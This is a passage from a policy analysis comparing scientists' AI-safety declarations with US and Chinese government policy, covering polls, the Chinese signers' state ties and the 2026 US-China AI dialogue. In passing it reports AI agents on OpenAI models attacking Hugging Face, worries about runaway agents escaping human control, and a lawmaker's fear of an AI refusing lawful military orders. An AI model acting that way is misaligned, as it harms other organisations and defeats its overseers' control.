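The phrase "normal technology" comes from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control. They don't mean that it is harmless.

Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. A laboratory may build a better model in months, but companies have to turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and armies have to learn to trust it. This takes especially long in dangerous settings, because regulators and customers demand evidence. A very capable AI system may have little power until people connect it to something important.

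Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that making models safe is the best defence against misuse, because a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email filter has a better chance of catching the fraud. They recommend what they call resilience, which includes stronger defences, better reporting of incidents and more evidence about risks. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands, partly because that concentrates power.

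Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with the London signers on a fair amount, including protecting power grids and sharing information about attacks. Their main disagreement is over access controls, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would be hard to enforce and could make society more fragile.

The statements contain two possible replies. The first is that dangerous uses may spread faster than beneficial ones, because criminals don't wait for regulators to approve a tool. This fits the London signers' one-year forecast for hacking. The second is that automated AI development, the Pacing the Frontier signers' main worry, could speed up progress inside a few laboratories before any hospital or bank had adopted the technology.

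The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 partly supported each side. It alarmed officials within weeks, much sooner than one would expect if AI spread as slowly as electricity did. But one of the government's main responses was to arrange early access so that defenders could repair their systems, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### What the American public wants

The signatories' worries are more common among the public than among AI experts. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults the same questions it asked AI experts. Seventeen percent of the adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the experts. Thirty-five percent of the adults thought major harm to humans was likely, compared with 20 percent of the experts.

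Two polls from September 2026 found widespread unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI technology in the US was developing too fast, and 8 percent too slowly. The question did not mention the drawbacks of slowing down.

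Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, though only 38 percent were very concerned. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). The public's priorities are therefore closer to those of the London statement than to those of the Shanghai statement.

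The public also supports rules. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, among 1,007 likely voters in June, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute favours regulation and worded the questions itself, but Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found much the same.

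At least one poll addressed the White House's likely objection that such questions leave out China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News survey of registered voters in December 2025, in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The appeal of the word "careful" probably widened that margin, but the AP-NORC poll points the same way. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

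Support drops when pollsters ask about international coordination. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the US should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI. Fifty-one percent said it should, and 49 percent preferred the US to act independently. Support for a deal with China could be lower, since some of those in favour may have been thinking of Britain or Japan, or higher, if voters thought a deal would bind a rival.

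Concern about AI has also become more partisan. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* shows a similar gap between the parties.

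| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues for Pew | August 2024 | More worried about too little AI regulation than too much | 64% | 55% |
| Fox News | May 2026 | The US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% |
| YouGov | September 2026 | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% |
| Labow for AP-NORC | September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

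Republican voters seem closer to the signatories on domestic AI rules and closer to the White House on international ones. Most voters in both parties would support regulating American AI companies, but a Republican president who wanted a treaty would first have to persuade his own party's voters.

These opinions may not put much pressure on politicians. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named it as one of their two most important issues. Officials can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote. AI became more prominent in politics over the following months, and data centres were an issue in several midterm races. But voters who are angry about data centres don't necessarily want red lines.

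### The public in Britain

The British public was also gloomier than researchers about the balance of risks and benefits. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 28 percent of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues put the same question to AI researchers in 2024, and 9 percent thought so.

The two groups agreed more about specific harms. Given a list, both most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later, but it suggests that a British minister who wanted to follow public opinion in 2023 would have addressed disinformation and cybercrime before loss of control.

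### Legislators, their staff and officials

There are few surveys of the people who make American AI policy, and the published ones mostly ask about topics other than catastrophic risk. The largest covered 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. This measures how officials use AI, which doesn't indicate how dangerous they think it is.

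HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 percent of the congressional aides who responded to a survey wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the number of such aides at about 12,000 and their average age at 27. Few people would object to a combination described as "reasonable", and an aide could want this mix only for rules on deepfakes.

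Members of Congress sound more divided than their aides. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, which draws on a journalist's database of members' public statements and bills, reports that views now largely follow party lines. Democrats mostly want more guardrails, and Republicans mostly favour a hands-off approach. Public statements may exaggerate the division, because members have reasons to stay close to their party's position.

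Lawmakers can sound different in a smaller setting. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee discussion in April at which members of both parties voiced widely varying fears about AI. One Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. One Republican worried that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from using lethal force. The Republican wanted something close to the opposite of what many safety advocates want.

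None of this shows what officials in the White House, the Commerce Department or the NSA believe about loss of control. Pew's experts included some who worked in government, but too few to report separately. Michael Kratsios's public scorn for "existential risk" could be typical of the administration, or many of his colleagues could privately disagree. Whether they do matters because Putnam traced the Bonn deal to allies of this kind inside each government.

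One pollster questioned more than 2,000 policymakers and staff about their use of AI, so such people can be reached. A future survey could ask them whether they would accept a verified limit on AI if Beijing accepted the same one. Some would not answer candidly, but even a rough result would probably be a better guide to American policy than another statement signed by professors.

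## The Chinese signatories and Beijing's policy

The Chinese scientists who sign these statements are closer to their government than the American signers are to theirs, but neither group has a mandate to commit its government to anything. The Chinese signatures probably show that Beijing tolerates the text. They are much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits on AI, because Chinese leaders have adopted much of the scientists' language about risk but few of their specific demands.

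### Who the recurring Chinese signers are

Most of the best-known Chinese signers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The main source on their links to the state is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. The organisers' *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page is the source for some of the other positions they hold.

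| Signer | Main post | Links to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two Tsinghua institutes and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | No government post listed; Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua AIR; former president of Baidu | No government post listed |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua; heads its institute for AI governance | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet |
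| Fu Ying | Heads Tsinghua's security studies centre | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of a national committee on AI governance |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | The academy has government backing |

The most official of these roles are advisory, so the people in them can urge the cabinet to accept a red line but can't accept one for it. Xue once chaired an expert committee for the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Zeng sits on what appears to be the same committee. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control.

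Fu is a former official, like Susan Rice and Mike Mullen. She signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, and IDAIS lists no post beside her name.

Tsinghua and Stuart Russell's university, Berkeley, are both public, and a job at Tsinghua is not a government post. But Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and Singer and colleagues write that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Chinese academics also often bring policy ideas to the country's leaders. A Berkeley professor is probably freer than a Tsinghua professor to contradict the government, but less likely to be listened to by it.

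Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Fu said it had government support, and an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed this that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Its exact relationship to the government is still unclear. As of June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its main role was to represent China in international discussions.

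This is the closest any of the scientists come to officially representing their government. They have the government's support to speak for China abroad, and no American signer can claim a similar role for the United States. But that support seems to cover only taking part in talks, and there is no sign that the association could agree to an inspection or a ban.

The paper CnAISDA presented in Paris called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines". The English version also called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human survival, while the Chinese version called only for early warning. The association's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. These differences are small, but both make the group sound more supportive of limits to foreign readers than to Chinese ones.

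### The Shanghai demands and the plan published a day later

Scientists released the Shanghai statement on 25 July 2025. The next day, in the same city, the World AI Conference published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives the text of the plan and summarizes the scientists' demands.

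Besides safety tests, the scientists wanted developers to warn the authorities if a model passed a critical threshold, such as being able to help a non-expert make biochemical weapons. The Action Plan supports risk assessments and testing systems, but sets no thresholds and does not require developers to report.

The two texts are closest on research, since the plan supports investment in making AI safer and easier to interpret. They differ most on red lines, which the plan doesn't mention. However, it suggests that countries share information about threats and recognise each other's safety testing platforms. Both measures would help to verify compliance with a red line if governments ever agreed on one.

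Only one of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, notes that the plan was issued by the conference rather than directly by the central government. It also found no government body publicly identified as responsible for carrying out the plan. Concordia AI presumably wants the plan to matter, so its doubts deserve some weight.

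WAICO moved faster, and on 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim differs from that of the international body the Shanghai signers wanted, which would share information about risks and promote common methods of evaluation and verification. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as bridging the "AI divide" by helping countries of the Global South to develop AI.

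The RCC, a communications organisation of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Promoting safe AI is one of its objectives, but neither description mentions red lines or verification. WAICO could take these up later, but without the United States as a member it couldn't verify a deal between the US and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

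### What China says at the UN and what Xi promised

Chinese officials have sometimes made statements very close to the scientists' own. In 2023, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The same year, the foreign ministry supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, a Californian non-profit that wants international limits on superintelligence.

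China's more practical proposals at the UN have mostly been about development. It promoted a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and it backed the UN's scientific panel but pressed it to focus on capacity-building. Such work also wins China friends and customers, and it places no limit on what Chinese companies may build, though a government can sincerely want both safety and development.

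Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*).

Xi's firm promises were to help developing countries and would not restrain any Chinese laboratory. He offered these countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, AI centres with six regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

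Analysts disagree about what Xi meant by losing control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes this was the first time he had mentioned the risk in connection with AI. But "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share the Shanghai signers' worry about AI developing goals of its own.

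### China's domestic rules and the London demands

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, but most address other dangers. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to run safety assessments, which mainly check for politically sensitive content. A regulation on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that rules for particular sectors and for labelling AI-generated content led to tougher enforcement in 2026.

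Beijing can impose obligations on AI companies, but its documents on catastrophic risk are mostly less binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 covered the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the Carnegie Endowment points out that it is "not a binding regulatory document". Twenty-two Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments by July 2025.

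State-backed laboratories already do some of the testing that the London signers want. A major testing institution added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July, Chinese authorities were also building a benchmark for large models that covers data leaks and made-up answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). A model could avoid both of these ordinary faults and still be excellent at hacking.

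| London demand | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National testing capacity | Met for cyberattacks, partly met for biology | Partly met by state-backed laboratories |
| Testing and delay under legal rules | Rejected on paper, partly met in practice | Not met, though new standards are in preparation |
| Control of access to the riskiest models | Partly met for cyber capabilities | Mostly unmet for open-weight models |
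| US-China coordination | Not met by August 2026 | Supported in general terms |

The London signers want the release of some open-weight models delayed, and this is the hardest point for Beijing. In his July speech, Xi encouraged open source, which helps Chinese models spread abroad. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. China introduced export controls on AI that autumn, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* argues that these do not mean the end of open-weight releases.

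The signers disagree about open models. In February 2025, Fu publicly challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about them. She accepted that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Five months later, she and Bengio both signed the Shanghai statement.

Misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists is the issue on which Beijing's position is closest to the London statement. In July 2026, the chair of the World AI Conference warned that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and called for emergency mechanisms to deal with misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. The warning came three months after the London meeting, but CnAISDA had already asked in 2025 for cooperation against the same groups, so the scientists in London may have been repeating an idea that Beijing already favored.

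Chinese policy may be moving further towards the scientists' position. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports, describes planned standards that would partly address the danger of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no date for the standards.

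### Reading a signature as permission

On one reading, scientists at Chinese state institutions sign only what the authorities tolerate, so a signature shows permission. The party's role in universities and the openness of the activity both support this reading. IDAIS scientists presented their statements to senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) advertised the London text on an official website. The university would be unlikely to publicize the signatures if it feared trouble over them.

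MIRI's memo relies on a strong version of this reading. It lists statements by Xi, Li and Chinese diplomats alongside those of Yao, Xue and Zeng as evidence that China is willing to cooperate on AI. The officials' statements are reasonable evidence of this, but the scientists' statements add less than the length of the list suggests, because a government may let a professor warn about extinction without sharing the worry.

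There seems to be no public account of a Chinese official approving or blocking a signature, so the view that the signatories had official permission is based mostly on how Chinese institutions work in general. The London text also does not criticise any government or company by name, so it is a poor test of what Beijing would forbid.

Scientists who speak with official permission can still go well beyond the official line. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference, which the premier attended, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. That was two years before Xi spoke publicly of losing control of it.

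### Reading a signature as image-building

Another reading is that Beijing gains a cooperative image from these statements without giving anything up. The signatures would then show little about whether it would ever restrain its own companies. The best support for this view comes from Singer and colleagues. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and they found few signs that the association would test Chinese models.

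Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests a commercial motive. As Chinese models catch up with American ones, Beijing has more reason to reassure foreign customers that it shares their concerns. In DigiChina's forum, Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposed only "modest requirements on foundation models", the large models that other AI products are built on.

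Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried and spent years pressing for such a body. A government that mainly wants good publicity can still make use of sincere scientists, who may accept this for the sake of access.

That access may have had some effect, though observers disagree about how much. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, many academic debates had limited influence on policymaking. Singer and colleagues were more hopeful because the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, said publicly in July that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control.

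The best evidence that Beijing's policy is about more than image would be a restriction that burdens Chinese companies. Schaefer (2026), of the consultancy Trivium China, sees signs of this in tighter regulation and a willingness to slow the release of new models. She attributes both to Beijing's preference for long-term development and social stability over racing to build the strongest model. If she is right, the government may accept some of the limits the scientists want, but for different reasons.

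The two readings are compatible, since a government may permit a statement because the statement does it no harm and makes it look good. Permission is then weak evidence, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose again that there is a 0.30 chance that Beijing will accept a demand. It would let its scientists sign with probability 0.90 if it is going to accept, and 0.70 if it is not. If the scientists sign whenever they are allowed to, their signatures raise the estimate only to about 0.36. A ban on signing would be stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to about 0.13.

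### Why the same signature means different things

Western scientists can sign statements against their governments' wishes. Russell worked on the second International AI Safety Report although the US government declined to endorse it. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders publicly discussed AI's "existential threat" with Zeng and Xue, two months after Michael Kratsios dismissed "speculative risks" in Delhi. Sanders did not need the president's approval, but a Chinese legislator would take a much greater risk by inviting American scientists to argue against Xi's policy.

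An American signature is therefore good evidence of what the signer thinks, but almost no evidence of what the US government will accept. A Chinese signature is slightly better evidence about the government, but less reliable evidence of the signer's full opinion, because someone with doubts about China's own AI plans may leave them out.

The difference between Chinese and American scientists is one of degree. American academics often depend on federal grants, and company employees usually need their employer to tolerate what they say. Chinese scientists can be blunt about the danger itself, as Yao's speech shows.

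Readers of a joint statement can easily confuse the two kinds of signature. Knowing that the Chinese signers have official connections, they may assume that the Americans do too, and mistake personal conviction for government consent. They may also take the Chinese signatures as support as independent as the Americans', and so mistake official tolerance for a commitment.

Judging by the invented numbers, such a text should change expectations only a little. If Beijing has a 0.36 chance of accepting a demand and Washington has a 0.31 chance, the chance that both accept is about 0.11 if they decide independently, compared with 0.09 without any signatures.

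Chinese officials could misread the statements as well. In July 2025, Hinton, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Officials who are used to scientists with access to the leadership might assume that visitors like Hinton have similar access in Washington, although he had no mandate from the US government.

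## September to November 2026: Washington dismisses the warnings and opens talks with Beijing

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Six days later his treasury secretary discussed AI risks with a Chinese vice premier in New York. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is close to something the London scientists had asked for in April, but accepted no limits on AI itself. Trade diplomacy and a cyberattack in July explain the talks at least as well as the scientists' statements do.

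### From Beijing in May to the White House in September

The talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May, where the US and China agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the summit that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He added that they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the US was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Bessent was using America's lead in the race with China to justify talks, although JD Vance and Michael Kratsios had cited that race as a reason to avoid rules.

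Former officials told Chow that such talks could help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government could want that information even if it wasn't very worried about AI.

In July, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the attack in an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and said the companies would need the government's help with "international coordination".

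Trump answered them two days later on social media. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put AI warnings in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. Trump went further than Kratsios, who at the UN had called existential risk an ideological fixation, because calling the warnings a hoax implies deliberate deception.

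On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists trade, critical minerals and AI as the subjects. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed to a formal AI dialogue with an emergency line for incidents. He hoped they could reach a shared view of the main risks, citing runaway AI agents and non-state actors as examples, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent, a member of the president's cabinet, made these remarks within a week of the president's posts.

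Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers for the Hugging Face attack and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, but he did not call for regulation.

Xi came to the White House on 24 September and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the incident channel, but they may still be right because a fact sheet isn't a formal agreement.

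### October and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump saw AI partly as a security problem. It doesn't show that he had changed his mind about AI taking over, since a president who cared only about beating China might have made the same appointment.

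Trump's tone softened in early November. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

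Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that on the same day he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. Trump opposed broad rules for American companies throughout the three months, and a channel for warning Beijing about an incident imposes none. His September posts are harder to reconcile with Bessent's worry about runaway agents. Perhaps Trump was rejecting only the most extreme scenario, or perhaps the two men disagreed. A disagreement could matter because, in Putnam's theory, officials who privately want a deal can make one possible. But Bessent's remarks show only that he wanted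 to talk about the risk, and he may not have wanted limits.

### Whether the dialogue has met, and who takes part

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first session of the US-China AI dialogue had taken place during the latest trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session therefore took place before the White House announced the dialogue.

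It is unclear whether the two governments held a second session. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen, and the two presidents did talk about AI there. But on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for November. There seems to be no public account of a separate session by early December. The governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the second session, held one privately or missed the November date.

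The only people publicly linked to the New York talks are Bessent, Greer and He, who all work on economic policy. No scientist who signs safety statements is known to have taken part on either side, though technical advisers may have attended without being named. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

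Beijing opened official talks with Washington through He, its trade negotiator. It announced no seat for the Chinese scientists behind CnAISDA, the association that speaks for China abroad on AI safety, even though the government supports their work abroad.

### The American and Chinese accounts

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' September texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The next session was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

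Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text doesn't use the term. The White House uses it to mean AI in general, while in the October 2025 appeal it means AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The name is therefore no evidence that the two governments are discussing what the signers want to prohibit.

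The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides "agreed" to map out an action plan for their relationship. The readout mentions AI only in Xi's remark that both countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention joint guardrails.

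The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean anything from an officer approving every strike to an officer only switching the system on.

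Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint security declaration in Shenzhen, but their meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The lack of an AI text may therefore mean that Washington and Beijing had not agreed on one, or that neither wanted to be bound by it.

A week before the Shenzhen summit, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the dialogue but accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the summit, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary by the aggregator BigGo Finance.

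### What Track II participants said about officials

Experts from the two countries also met unofficially in 2026. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several Track II discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. She described a "sense of shared vulnerability" in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

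The participants' clearest examples of influence on governments come from the Biden years. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, said that after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how to resume them. American officials then negotiated over those ideas through formal channels, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that years of unofficial discussion had made the 2024 understanding on AI and nuclear weapons possible.

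In Beran's case, a government was using unofficial meetings to test its own ideas. This does connect Track II to policy, but in the opposite direction from scientists persuading officials to accept red lines.

Scott Kennedy of CSIS, which runs its own Track II talks, said such talks needed some government support on both sides and that he saw "a vacuum" in leadership. Experts told NPR on 18 September that Trump and Xi were unlikely to change the cycle of competition and mistrust over AI. They were probably right about the mistrust, but the governments agreed to the dialogue two days later. People close to the Track II discussions may not have known what the negotiators were preparing.

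Track II organisers do have some contact with the administration. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several such dialogues and that Beran was about to lead. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The speech let experts hear from Bessent, but it doesn't show that they influenced him.

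### How the agreed items match the scientists' demands

| Item | Closest demand from scientists | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | London: leading AI countries should share signs of AI-enabled attacks | Fairly close, but with no public rules for using it |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | London: the US and China should take special responsibility for coordination | Partial, since they agreed to talk but took on no joint duties |
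| Exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expected | London and Shanghai: test models before release | Weak, since comparing methods doesn't oblige anyone to test |
| Human involvement in military decisions, reported by Bessent | Red lines call: keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, offered as an example | Partial and unwritten |
| Nothing announced | Shanghai: verifiable red lines and a coordinating international body | None |
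| Nothing announced | London: mandatory DNA screening and control of access to risky models | None |

By December the two governments had partly met the London demand for US-China coordination, which was still unmet in August. This fits the pattern of the previous two years, in which Washington moved towards the scientists' positions on attacks and incidents but hardly at all on limits to AI.

Anyone who relied on the scientists' statements in the summer would have been roughly right about the subject of the talks but too optimistic about their content. Trump's posts of 14 September were a worse guide because they gave no hint of any talks. The best guide was the May announcement that the two governments would hold talks, which came from officials with a mandate and could be understood without checking who had signed it.

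The military understanding is partly a measure the scientists had not requested, because neither the Shanghai nor the London statement called for human control of conventional weapons. If the governments did agree to it, they went further on this than on several measures the scientists had requested. One case is far too few to compare how often governments adopt proposals that scientists have signed with how often they adopt others.

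### Rival explanations for the overlap

The governments agreed in May to hold talks, so the Hugging Face attack in July, the AI company staff's petition later that month and Amodei's September essay can't have prompted that agreement. Those events could only have affected what the talks covered or how quickly they moved. The London meeting and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos both came in April, early enough to have influenced the summit.

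**AI incidents.** The attack on Hugging Face probably best explains the incident channel. After one company's agents attacked another company, Washington had an obvious reason to want a way to tell Beijing if an attack was an accident. Bessent discussed the attack and runaway agents in the same interview in which he described the emergency line. Mythos had already made officials take AI-enabled hacking more seriously.

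**Summit diplomacy.** Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials needed things to announce. A trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and AI was on the agenda of the talks about extending it. A dialogue was easy to agree on because it didn't need the Senate's approval or bind any company. The need for announcements would explain why economic officials ran the talks and why the governments announced the channel before saying how it would work. It explains less well why they chose AI rather than an easier subject.

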